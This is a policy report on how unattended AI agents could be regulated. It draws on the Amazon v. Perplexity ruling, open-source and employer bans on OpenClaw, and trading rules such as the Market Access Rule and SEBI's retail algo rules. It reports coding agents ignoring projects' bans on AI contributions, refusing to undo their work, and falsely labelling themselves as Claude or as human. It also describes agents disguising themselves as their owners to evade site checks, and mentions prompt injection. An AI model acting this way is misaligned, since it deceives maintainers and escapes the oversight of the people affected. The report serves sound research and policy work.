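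This could be a strong rule, because regulators can find and fine a supplier, and the supplier would rather refuse an order than pay a fine. A regulator could send test orders from an unregistered agent and see which suppliers filled them. Such tests would work better here than with payments, because the violation is the supplier's own failure to check, which a test order reveals.

The supplier would still need to know that it was dealing with an agent. The owners of an A-corp might also put $100 into it and abandon it when it owed $10,000, unless the law made them add capital or buy insurance. Agents run an A-corp by design, so the proposal would legalise unattended agents and make somebody pay for the damage. A government that wanted to ban unattended agents could adopt the duty to check but register only supervised agents, though it would still need a way to verify the supervision.

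### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even without a register, a site can try to keep agents out under existing law, as Amazon did in the first major American case. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks, demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025.

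Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

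On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, basing its reasoning on how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The user's browser then contacts Amazon, and on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never did so themselves. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read that word to mean a person and considered the assistant a tool, so it concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

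The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading. Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The judges found this weak evidence of the serious harm that an injunction requires.

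Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that sites would lose the power to set terms for agents entering their systems. A software industry group supported the request, warning of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

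The case continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has amended its complaint to allege that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeals court. The ruling depended heavily on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could matter a lot. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

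The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether a company would be liable if its own servers contacted the site, or if its agent acted more independently. The second case could include an agent that starts on a timer and shops while its owner sleeps, since Perplexity's assistant acted only when a user told it to. The judges also didn't decide whether Perplexity had broken any contract.

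The hacking law is now a poor tool in the western states for excluding agents that work through the user's own computer. Sites can still block agents technically and enforce their terms of service. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the hacking law but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Sites may be less willing to sue their own customers for using an AI browser.

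The ruling is more helpful to a regulator looking for the responsible person. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user's account often leads to a name, an address and a payment card. The company behind the agent may also be liable. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, even if hacking law may not. Neither route leads to someone like the matplotlib agent's deployer, whose account had no real name on it.

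### When the agent looks like its owner

The assistant in Comet used its owner's browser and login, and any deployer can set up an agent the same way. For example, a scaffold can operate an ordinary browser on the shop's computer, where the owner has already signed in to the courier's site.

| How the agent arrives | What the courier's site sees | How the site can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| With a signature | The agent's provider, and perhaps its owner | Remove it from the list |
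| Unsigned, from a rented server | An address belonging to a hosting company | Block the address |
| In the owner's browser | The owner's login and usual connection | Guess from its behaviour |

A site might notice that a visitor clicks too fast or never moves the mouse, but a scaffold can add pauses and mouse movements. Stricter tests would also flag people with disabilities who use software to click and type for them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that S. 5051 doesn't address agents that act "as" the user. The bill assumes agents will use a separate channel, and an owner whose agent can use the ordinary one has little reason to register. If the pottery shop's agent can pass for the shop's owner, the benefit of running it unattended goes back up to $6,000 a year.

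This disguise hides the agent but not the owner. If the agent makes fifty false bookings, the courier knows whose account to close. So sites can often find someone to hold responsible for damage, though they can't tell whether a human was watching.

### Proving that a visitor is human

A site could instead ask every visitor to prove that a real person is behind the account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without revealing who the person is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person's phone can then prove mathematically to a website that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so two sites can't link their records of the same visitor.

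The case for personhood credentials is that the alternatives are getting worse. Models can solve many of the picture puzzles that sites have used to keep bots out, and a site that gives up on puzzles may start demanding passports or phone numbers. A personhood credential reveals less than either. It also makes bans last. GitHub could have suspended the matplotlib agent's account and stopped the agent's deployer from opening another with the same credential, without learning the deployer's name.

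Requiring a different person's credential for each account would also make large numbers of fake accounts expensive. Suppose a spammer opens 1,000 accounts at 10 cents each, for $100. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, renting 1,000 of them would cost $20,000.

The first objection to these credentials is that some people couldn't get them. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others don't own a smartphone. Issuers can use biometrics instead of documents, as the company World does by scanning people's irises, but in 2024 regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans. Even with sound cryptography, an issuer gains the power to decide who counts as a person online. A government could pressure the issuer to deny credentials to critics, and an error could shut someone out of many services at once.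 Whistleblowers might also distrust the promise of anonymity. Adler and colleagues acknowledge these risks to access, free expression and the balance of power, and want issuers and sites to guard against them.

The bigger drawback for a ban on unattended agents is that a credential can't show who is at the keyboard. The shop owner is a real person with one account, and can prove it in the morning, then leave the browser to the agent for the rest of the day. A site could ask for a fresh fingerprint at every booking, but its human customers would have to provide one too. Credentials seem worth requiring where the harm comes from mass fake accounts, such as on social networks, but hard to justify on a courier's booking page.

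### Why open weights matter less here

These checks, like a bank's limit on refunds, don't depend on the model. The agent needs the same signature, login or proof of personhood whether it runs on Claude or on a copy of Qwen on the shop's own computer.

Open weights weaken any identifier meant to certify the model itself. Chan and colleagues propose letting a site look up an agent's safety certifications, but an owner with the weights could register a certified model and then run an altered one under the same key. Unless the hardware could prove which program was running, the site would have to trust the owner.

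## Have bans on unattended agents worked where they have been tried?

Some organisations have already made their own rules against unattended agents. Volunteer software projects have banned such agents, and in early 2026 several companies and Chinese state bodies restricted OpenClaw. These rules are much narrower than a national ban, but people have had to apply them to real agents and staff.

### Software projects that turn agents away

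Open-source projects let strangers propose changes to their code. GitHub calls these proposals pull requests, and each one enters the project only if a maintainer, who is often unpaid, merges it. Agents have made pull requests easy to write, but somebody still has to review them.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 AI policies from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. About 83 per cent of the policies permit or encourage AI-written code and 15 per cent forbid it. 67 per cent require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code before submitting it.

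Some projects have rules specifically against unattended agents. The policy of python-attrs, a Python library, reads "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw." Starship, which customises the command line, prohibits any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, directly instructs any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets.

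Bans on autonomous agents are still uncommon. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions, of which 26 were such bans. At most about 9 per cent of the policies they studied contain one. Projects more often threaten to close poor pull requests with little or no review (91 of the 188) or to ban the people who send them (39).

All these measures are meant mainly to save reviewers' time. Suppose a project receives 100 worthless pull requests a month. Reviewing them properly, at half an hour each, takes 50 hours. Closing each one after a minute's glance takes less than two hours in total, but a maintainer working that fast will sometimes close an honest beginner's work too.

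Maintainers can't see whether a human approved a pull request, so some projects judge by behaviour. Vitest, a tool for testing software, labels a suspicious submission "maybe automated" and closes it after three days unless a real person responds. The Python library Requests threatens to permanently ban accounts that act like bots, for instance by sending pull requests in bulk, even if a human is behind them. That rule is easier to apply because the maintainers don't have to work out whether a human was involved.

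### Do agents obey a written ban?

The instruction in llama.cpp works only if an agent reads and follows it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tests how often agents do so. Its benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 issues (reports of bugs to fix) from 49 real projects. Each issue tests one rule from the project's policy: don't contribute AI work, disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a certain step to a human.

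In each run, the agent received an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and had to produce a finished contribution with a description. The researchers submitted nothing to the real projects. Each of the four agents made 280 runs. It first attempted all 106 issues with no added reminder, then repeated 87 of them twice, once with a general reminder to follow the project's AI policy and once with the relevant rule quoted word for word. The researchers put the reminder or quotation in a file that the scaffold loads at the start. They did not repeat the other 19 issues because the rule was already in such a file.

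An agent that broke a rule unaided was also told once which rule it had broken and asked to fix the submission. The table shows how often each agent refused to contribute to projects that banned AI contributions, or withdrew its work from them.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
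| General reminder | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Ban quoted | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Told of the violation | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The agents refused in at most 10 per cent of runs when the ban was quoted, and withdrew in at most 23 per cent when explicitly asked to. The claim in the paper's abstract that the agents never refused under any condition is slightly too strong.

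With about 30 runs per cell, a zero doesn't prove that an agent never refuses. If an agent refuses with probability r, the chance of seeing no refusals in 30 runs is

(1 − r)³⁰

This probability falls to 2.5 per cent only when r reaches 11.6 per cent, so an agent that refused one time in nine could still have scored 0 of 30. At that rate, a project would still receive eight banned submissions for every one an agent held back.

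Ignorance of the rules explains some of this. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, excluding issues where the scaffold loaded the rule automatically. But quoting the ban to them changed very little.

The same agents were much better at following rules that required them to add something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 11 of 30 unaided runs and in 23 of 30 when the rule was quoted to it. When told of the omission, it corrected 18 of the 19 unaided failures. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 1 of 25 unaided runs and in every run once told to. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will extend their work when asked but resist undoing it.

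Disclosures were sometimes false, however. In some runs GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek signed their work as Claude, and agents ticked boxes stating that no AI had taken part. A maintainer who relied on these statements to sort pull requests would mistake some agents for humans.

Most of the refusal tests used bans on AI work of any kind, so the most relevant results for a ban on unattended agents are those for the rule that reserves a step for a human. In 37 unaided runs, no agent left the reserved step to a human. After the explicit message, DeepSeek did so in 3 of 9 runs and the other agents never did. These results are very rough because there were only nine or ten runs per agent.

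The risk of sabotage only partly excuses the agents for ignoring the ban. Their user had asked them to fix a bug, and an agent that dropped its task whenever a stranger's file told it to would be easy to sabotage. Chinese officials warned about OpenClaw partly because hidden instructions on a web page can mislead it. But this risk doesn't explain why most agents ignored the ban when Yang and colleagues quoted it in a file that exists to give agents instructions.

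The benchmark covers only simple bugs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Yang and colleagues argue that capability makes agents more stubborn, because GPT-5.5 never withdrew its work when asked, while the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew its work twice. But a difference of two runs in 30 could easily be chance. Still, nothing in the results suggests that waiting for better models would solve the problem.

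### Control outside the agent

Yang and colleagues advise projects that are serious about a ban to enforce it with a control the agent can't override, such as an automatic check that blocks the merge, a required human review, or a bot that closes pull requests written by AI. A bot can only close pull requests it recognises as AI-written, so it mostly catches agents that disclose that they are AI. Human review covers every submission, including disguised ones, but it takes up the time the ban was supposed to save.

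In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh could keep the agent's code out of the library without knowing who had deployed it, but he had no control over its blog.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that developers could train models to treat stopping as a success. This might help with ordinary users who have never read a project's rules, but not with a deployer who retrains an open-weight model.

### Employers that banned OpenClaw

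Employers have more power over their staff than maintainers have over strangers. In February 2026 three South Korean technology companies restricted OpenClaw: the search company Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun (Karrot). *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) quotes Kakao as saying that its notice covered the company's internal network and work devices and was meant to protect its information. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* attributes the bans to fears that an agent with access to trade secrets and personal data might malfunction or leak them.

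China's restrictions followed in March and covered many more organisations. According to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only needed approval first. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

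Reuters also found that restrictions varied. One of its two sources said regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, at a government agency, said the agency had only advised staff against installing it. Both spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how widespread the ban was.

Meanwhile, other parts of the Chinese state were promoting OpenClaw. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that a development zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in computing vouchers for OpenClaw projects. A district of Shenzhen used OpenClaw to build an agent for its civil servants. Beijing was worried about hackers and leaked data on state computers, but did not object to unattended agents in general.

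Bankers told Liao and Chen that banks' internal networks strictly restricted tools such as OpenClaw, while some brokerages were trying OpenClaw out for research and reports. The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body, published a risk notice that had no legal force of its own. According to MLex, the association urged consumers to keep OpenClaw off devices they used for financial services and warned institutions not to give it customer data.

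### Who could check

The Star reports that several organisations in China checked compliance by telling employees who had already installed OpenClaw to report it to their superiors. The superiors would then arrange a security check and possibly have it removed. This method relied on employees being honest, and those who expected trouble had a reason to say nothing.

An employer that manages its staff's laptops can check them for OpenClaw without asking. Okta's *Detecting OpenClaw at Sign-In* (2026) describes a feature that inspects a device when its user logs in to work systems. An administrator can write rules that look for OpenClaw among the installed or running programs, search for its settings files, or check whether the computer is listening for connections on a particular port. Okta sells this software, and its page shows what an employer could do, which may be more than Kakao or the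 Chinese banks did.

Such a check finds only known software. OpenClaw had two earlier names and has dozens of derivatives, so a rule that searched only for "openclaw" could miss a close copy, and it would certainly miss a home-made loop of a hundred lines. The check also doesn't show whether anyone approves the agent's steps. An inspector enforcing a ban on unattended agents would need to know that, but Kakao doesn't, because it restricted OpenClaw regardless of how its employees use it.

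The cases differ mainly in whether the rule-maker also controlled something the agent needed.

| Rule | What the rule-maker controls | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source bans on unattended agents | The decision to merge | Submit the agent's work as a human's |
| llama.cpp's instruction to agents, taken alone | Nothing | Ignore it |
| Kakao's restriction | Work devices and the internal network | Use a personal laptop on another connection |
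| Chinese state bodies' bans for staff | Office computers and the office network | Use a personal phone on mobile data |
| The ban for military families | Nothing reported | Install it at home |

A notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, is weaker still. It advises people not to install OpenClaw on their main work devices and mentions no checks or penalties.

A managed laptop raises p, the chance that an employee is caught, and an employee who is caught may be fired. An agent that saves an hour a week is hardly worth that risk. The pottery shop's owner has no employer to inspect the laptop or block the connection, so a government would have to do this itself or rely on the bank and the courier to enforce the ban.

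### Did people comply?

Neither The Star nor Reuters reports how many people removed OpenClaw, how many kept it or whether anyone was punished. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says use of the program continued to grow despite the warnings. It could have grown even if everyone at Kakao complied, since most users work elsewhere. An executive at the company Zafran Security told Fortune (2026) that there was little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about OpenClaw, but this was a prediction.

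A fall in use wouldn't prove that the bans worked, either. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that many Chinese users lost their enthusiasm in less than a month because setting up an agent was too difficult, slow and expensive. Some people who stopped using OpenClaw after the March notices would have stopped anyway.

An employer could collect better evidence without much difficulty. A bank that checks what software is on its laptops could count the copies of OpenClaw before its ban and a month later, then survey staff anonymously to learn how many had moved their agents to personal machines.

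Much of the record for open-source projects is already public. Hora and colleagues propose research on whether the countermeasures reduce poor submissions without driving away good contributors. Such a study could compare similar projects with and without a ban, but it would have to account for undisclosed AI work. If pull requests labelled as AI work fell by half after a ban, deployers might have withdrawn their agents or might only have stopped labelling the pull requests.

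## What does the regulation of algorithmic trading show?

Kakao could restrict OpenClaw because it controlled its employees' laptops and network. Financial regulators have a similar advantage over trading programs, because a program can reach a stock exchange only through a member firm's connection. American regulators have used this since 2010 to control software that acts without a human approving each step.

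A trading program chooses what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and sends the order itself. EU law defines algorithmic trading partly as trading in which a computer sets details of the order "with limited or no human intervention". A simple trading program is about as easy to write as an agent loop. It needs a source of prices, a rule such as "buy when the price falls 2 per cent" and a connection to a broker.

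Such a program can do damage faster than anyone can watch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave an example when it adopted its main rule on the subject, in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and nobody noticed for two minutes, it could send

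1,000 × 120 = 120,000 orders

At an average of 300 shares and $20 a share, those orders would be worth $720 million.

The SEC left people free to write nearly any trading program they liked and controlled which orders could reach an exchange. It could have made a person approve every order, but that would have ended fast trading. One exception is that brokerage staff must register if they design or significantly modify trading algorithms, a duty that doesn't apply to hobbyists who write them at home. The requirement is in a 2016 notice listed in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokerage industry's own regulator.

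### The American rule, order by order

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through one. Each order carries a broker's identifier, and that broker is legally responsible for it. But by 2010, some brokers were letting fast-trading customers use their identifiers to send orders straight to the exchange. When this access was "naked", nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, and the broker might not know what its customer was doing.

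The SEC's Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, ended this. A broker now has to run every order through automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. In outline they look like this:

```
1  if exposure(customer) + order.value > credit_limit(customer): reject
2  if order.price or order.size is out of range: reject
3  if order looks like a duplicate: reject
4  if trading is halted or customer is barred from this share: reject
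5  send(order)
```

For line 1, the broker sets a credit limit for each customer in advance, after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading habits. Exposure has to include orders that the customer has sent but nobody has filled yet, because a runaway program could otherwise send thousands before the first trades were counted. The SEC lets brokers discount those open orders if their records show that few get filled:

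exposure = shares already bought + open orders × share usually filled

Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has bought $400,000 of shares and has $2 million in open orders, a tenth of which usually goes through. If the broker counts only that tenth, the customer's exposure is $600,000, and the broker can accept another small order. Without this discount, the exposure would be $2.4 million, and the broker would have to refuse.

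Lines 2 and 3 catch mistakes by people as well as programs. The SEC's example is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Line 4 covers legal restrictions. After line 5, the broker's surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of any resulting trade. The broker must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

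The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, although it can hand some of them to another registered broker that knows the customer better. The SEC had learned that some brokers simply relied on their customers' assurances. Several firms commenting on the proposal wanted the exchanges to run certain checks instead, but the SEC kept the brokers primarily responsible.

The agent loop is very different, because its approval step sits in the deployer's own program, where the deployer can delete it. A trader can remove every safety check from a trading program, but its orders still have to pass the broker's checks. Those checks apply whether the order came from a person, a closed model or a downloaded copy of Qwen. But the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the order, and the broker doesn't have to find out whether a human did.

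### What Europe added

The EU put more duties on the trading firms themselves. Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, has applied since January 2018. It requires a firm that uses algorithms to trade to tell its national regulator and the exchange, and the regulator can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. A technical standard under the law requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market, introduce them cautiously, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange.

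Two of the standard's other requirements would transfer quite well to agents. The first is that after an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee restarts it. A pottery shop's agent could likewise stop after ten refunds and wait for the owner, which is one way to limit how many steps an agent takes before a human checks its work. The second is that a firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

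Germany had already gone further on labelling with a 2013 law on high-frequency trading, which requires traders on German exchanges to mark each order that an algorithm generated and identify the algorithm. MiFID II extended the idea across the EU. The label is a kind of agent identifier, but it is easier to enforce than one on the open web because the exchange knows which member sent the order and can discipline that member for a false label. Speed can also expose algorithmic orders marked as manual, since a person can't type fifty orders in a second. An algorithm that sent one order an hour would be much easier to pass off as a person.

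### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in America, handling about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, more than a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, a software fault cost it over $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

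Knight's order router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those out until the original was filled. The router's old Power Peg function had done the same job until Knight stopped using it in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, to be switched on by the same setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg had no way to stop sending orders, and the router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By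 the time Knight stopped it 45 minutes later, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

People at Knight had several chances to stop this. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched the unwanted positions grow on a monitoring screen, which couldn't block orders. Engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

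An automatic limit would have worked much better than the people watching. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a working limit would have tripped almost at once.

The Market Access Rule already required such a limit. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule since at least July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with it. Knight had no adequate check on orders as they left the router and no firm-wide capital limit that could block them. Its compliance department had reviewed the controls and judged them good enough. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate. Because of a drafting error, it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

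Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost it. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the rule. It came more than two years after brokers had to start complying, and only after the loss had made the failure public.

The earlier condition for compliance, pF + c > b, doesn't explain Knight's behaviour very well, because it assumes that violators know they are breaking the rule. Knight lost $460 million without the missing limit, so it had a strong reason to install one, but it thought it already complied. A larger fine might have made the reviewers more careful, but an inspector who sent a flood of test orders through the router would have been more likely to find the gap. Knight was also checking orders from its own software, and a bank that both ran an agent and approved the agent's payments could make the same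 mistake.

### The attempt to reach the source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, tried to control traders and their programs directly. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required many firms that used algorithms and connected directly to an exchange to register for the first time. They would also have had to keep their source code available for the CFTC or the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena.

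Trading firms objected strongly, since a firm's code may be its most valuable secret and a leak from a government computer could ruin the firm. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. It would register only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, and its commissioners would have to vote before staff could demand code without a subpoena. This didn't satisfy the critics. The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020.

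In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, must put electronic orders through its own risk controls before they trade, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. So after five years, the CFTC also ended up regulating the point where orders enter the market.

A similar register for agents would probably meet less resistance over secrecy, because the code of mini-SWE-agent and OpenClaw is already public. But an inspector would learn much less from an agent's code than from a trading program's, which largely determines what the program will buy. An agent's scaffold mostly passes text back and forth, and the decisions come from the model's weights, which no inspector can read like a program.

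### India's rules for people who automate at home

Most of the rules discussed so far were written for professionals. India's are closer to the problem of cheap agents because they cover private individuals who automate their own trading. Large investors in India already had approved ways to trade by algorithm, but individuals increasingly wanted to as well, often with programs bought from small software vendors that nobody supervised. In February 2025 the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), responded with a circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*.

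SEBI chose to regulate vendors through brokers and stock exchanges rather than directly. A broker is the "principal" and any vendor using its connection is the broker's agent, so the broker has to handle customers' complaints about the vendor's program. Brokers can deal only with vendors on a list kept by the exchanges. A vendor that refuses to join the list can go on writing programs, but its customers can't lawfully connect them to a broker.

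Suppose the pottery shop's owner lives in Pune and wants a program to invest the shop's spare cash. The requirements depend on where the program comes from and how fast it trades.

| | Owner's own program, up to 10 orders a second | Owner's own program, above 10 | Program from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with the exchange | None for the individual program | Required, through the broker | Required for each program |
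| Identifier on orders | Generic | Unique to the program | Unique to the program |
| Who else may use it | Close family | Close family | The vendor's customers |

SEBI let the industry set the speed limit. Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025), a large broker's summary of the National Stock Exchange's (NSE) rules, gives the limit as 10 orders a second for each exchange and market segment. Brokers must reject orders from an unregistered program that exceeds this limit, according to Kotak Neo's *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*.

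The owner's program also needs its own access key and a static IP address (a network address that doesn't change). The broker keeps a list of approved addresses. FYERS's *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*, another broker's help page, says that FYERS rejects orders from any other address and that customers must log in with two forms of identification every trading day. So if the program misbehaves, the broker knows whose it is, which the matplotlib volunteer never found out. The owner needs to do little more than set up a fixed address and log in each morning.

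If a registered program goes wrong, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to stop every order carrying that program's identifier. This would work less well for small home-made programs, because many of them may share a generic identifier, and switching it off would stop them all. To stop just one, somebody would have to block that customer's key.

SEBI also distinguishes programs whose logic the user can see and reproduce from "black boxes". A vendor that sells a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the program, and register it again whenever its logic changes. A trading agent built on a language model would almost certainly be a black box. It is less clear whether the vendor would have to register the agent again every time the model's developer released an update.

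The rules don't limit unattended trading as such. A home-made program could send 216,000 orders in a six-hour trading day without exceeding 10 a second, while an OpenClaw agent that ran every half hour and placed one order each time would send about a dozen. The daily login requires a person once a day, unless the owner automates it by giving the program the password and the secret used to generate the login codes. A slow agent could avoid the special connection by clicking through the broker's ordinary website in the owner's browser. Its orders would still come from the owner's account, and the broker's usual limits would still apply.

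### Delays and loopholes

SEBI's rules were due to start on August 1, 2025. In July it postponed them to October 1, and in September it gave brokers that weren't ready another extension, because most brokers needed more time to change their systems (SEBI (2025)). Those given the extension had to apply to register a product and at least one strategy by the end of October, complete registration in November and join a test session by January 3, 2026. Any that missed these deadlines couldn't take on new customers for this kind of trading from January 5. The full rules have applied to every broker since April 1, 2026.

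The threat of losing new customers was well chosen because it affects a broker immediately and SEBI doesn't have to prove that anyone has been harmed. Brokers have also turned compliance into a business. In October 2026 Bajaj Broking (2026) launched a platform that offers customers ready-made strategies already registered with an exchange, as well as tools for building their own. Easy access to legal programs gives investors less reason to look for illegal ones.

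People soon found that the weak point was the lighter treatment of investors who write their own programs. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), strategies have to run on the broker's servers unless they belong to "tech-savvy" clients, who can run their own behind a static IP address. A vendor could therefore avoid putting its program on the broker's servers if the broker classed the vendor's customers as tech-savvy. On November 20, 2026, NSE issued a circular telling brokers and vendors to give static IP access only to tech-savvy clients, and Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026) reports that this excludes investors who use vendors' ready-made programs.

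Under the circular, brokers must get a signed statement from each such client confirming that they qualify and waiving the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the program's logic. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) gives the penalty for failing to get one as ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹1 lakh (₹100,000, or roughly $1,000). A broker reaches the maximum at 20 clients, so one with 500 unsigned clients would pay ₹200 per client, which it might earn back in a few days' commissions. Because the penalty is for a missing signature, a broker could also avoid it by getting a client who can't program to sign.

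NSE's warning suggests that misclassification was common enough to worry the exchange, but it doesn't show how many brokers did it. The full rules have applied to every broker for only eight months, so it is too early to judge whether they have reduced investors' losses. But they show that a regulator can supervise automation that people build themselves without inspecting their homes, provided the programs need a broker.

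IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026) reports that SEBI is finalising guidelines on the responsible use of AI that include kill switches and human oversight.

### Where agents pass a similar gate

Checking orders before they reach the exchange works in share trading because of conditions that are mostly absent elsewhere. An order has no effect until it reaches an exchange, and it can get there only through a firm that could lose its licence. Each order is a short, standard message with a price, a quantity and the name of a share, so a computer can check it in a fraction of a second. It also leaves a record that can be traced to a customer.

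An email has none of these advantages. The pottery shop's agent could send one through any of thousands of providers, or from its own server, and a provider would have to understand the message to know whether it was an apology or a threat. The matplotlib agent's blog post was just as hard to check in advance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so checks at its official access points wouldn't have helped.

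Some things that agents do come much closer to share trading:

| What the agent does | Who controls the entrance | What they can check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares | A licensed broker | Price, size, credit limit |
| Sends a refund | A bank or card processor | Amount, original payment, daily total |
| Texts thousands of Americans | A messaging company and the mobile networks | The sender's registration, number of texts |
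| Orders custom-made DNA | A synthesis company | The customer, and the sequence against known dangers |
| Publishes a blog post | One of many hosts, or nobody | Very little about whether it is true |
| Breaks into a server | Nobody | Nothing |

Even in the first four rows, some agents could get past the gate. Some DNA suppliers screen orders less carefully than others, and an agent that trades cryptocurrency on a decentralised exchange (a set of programs on a blockchain) doesn't need a broker.

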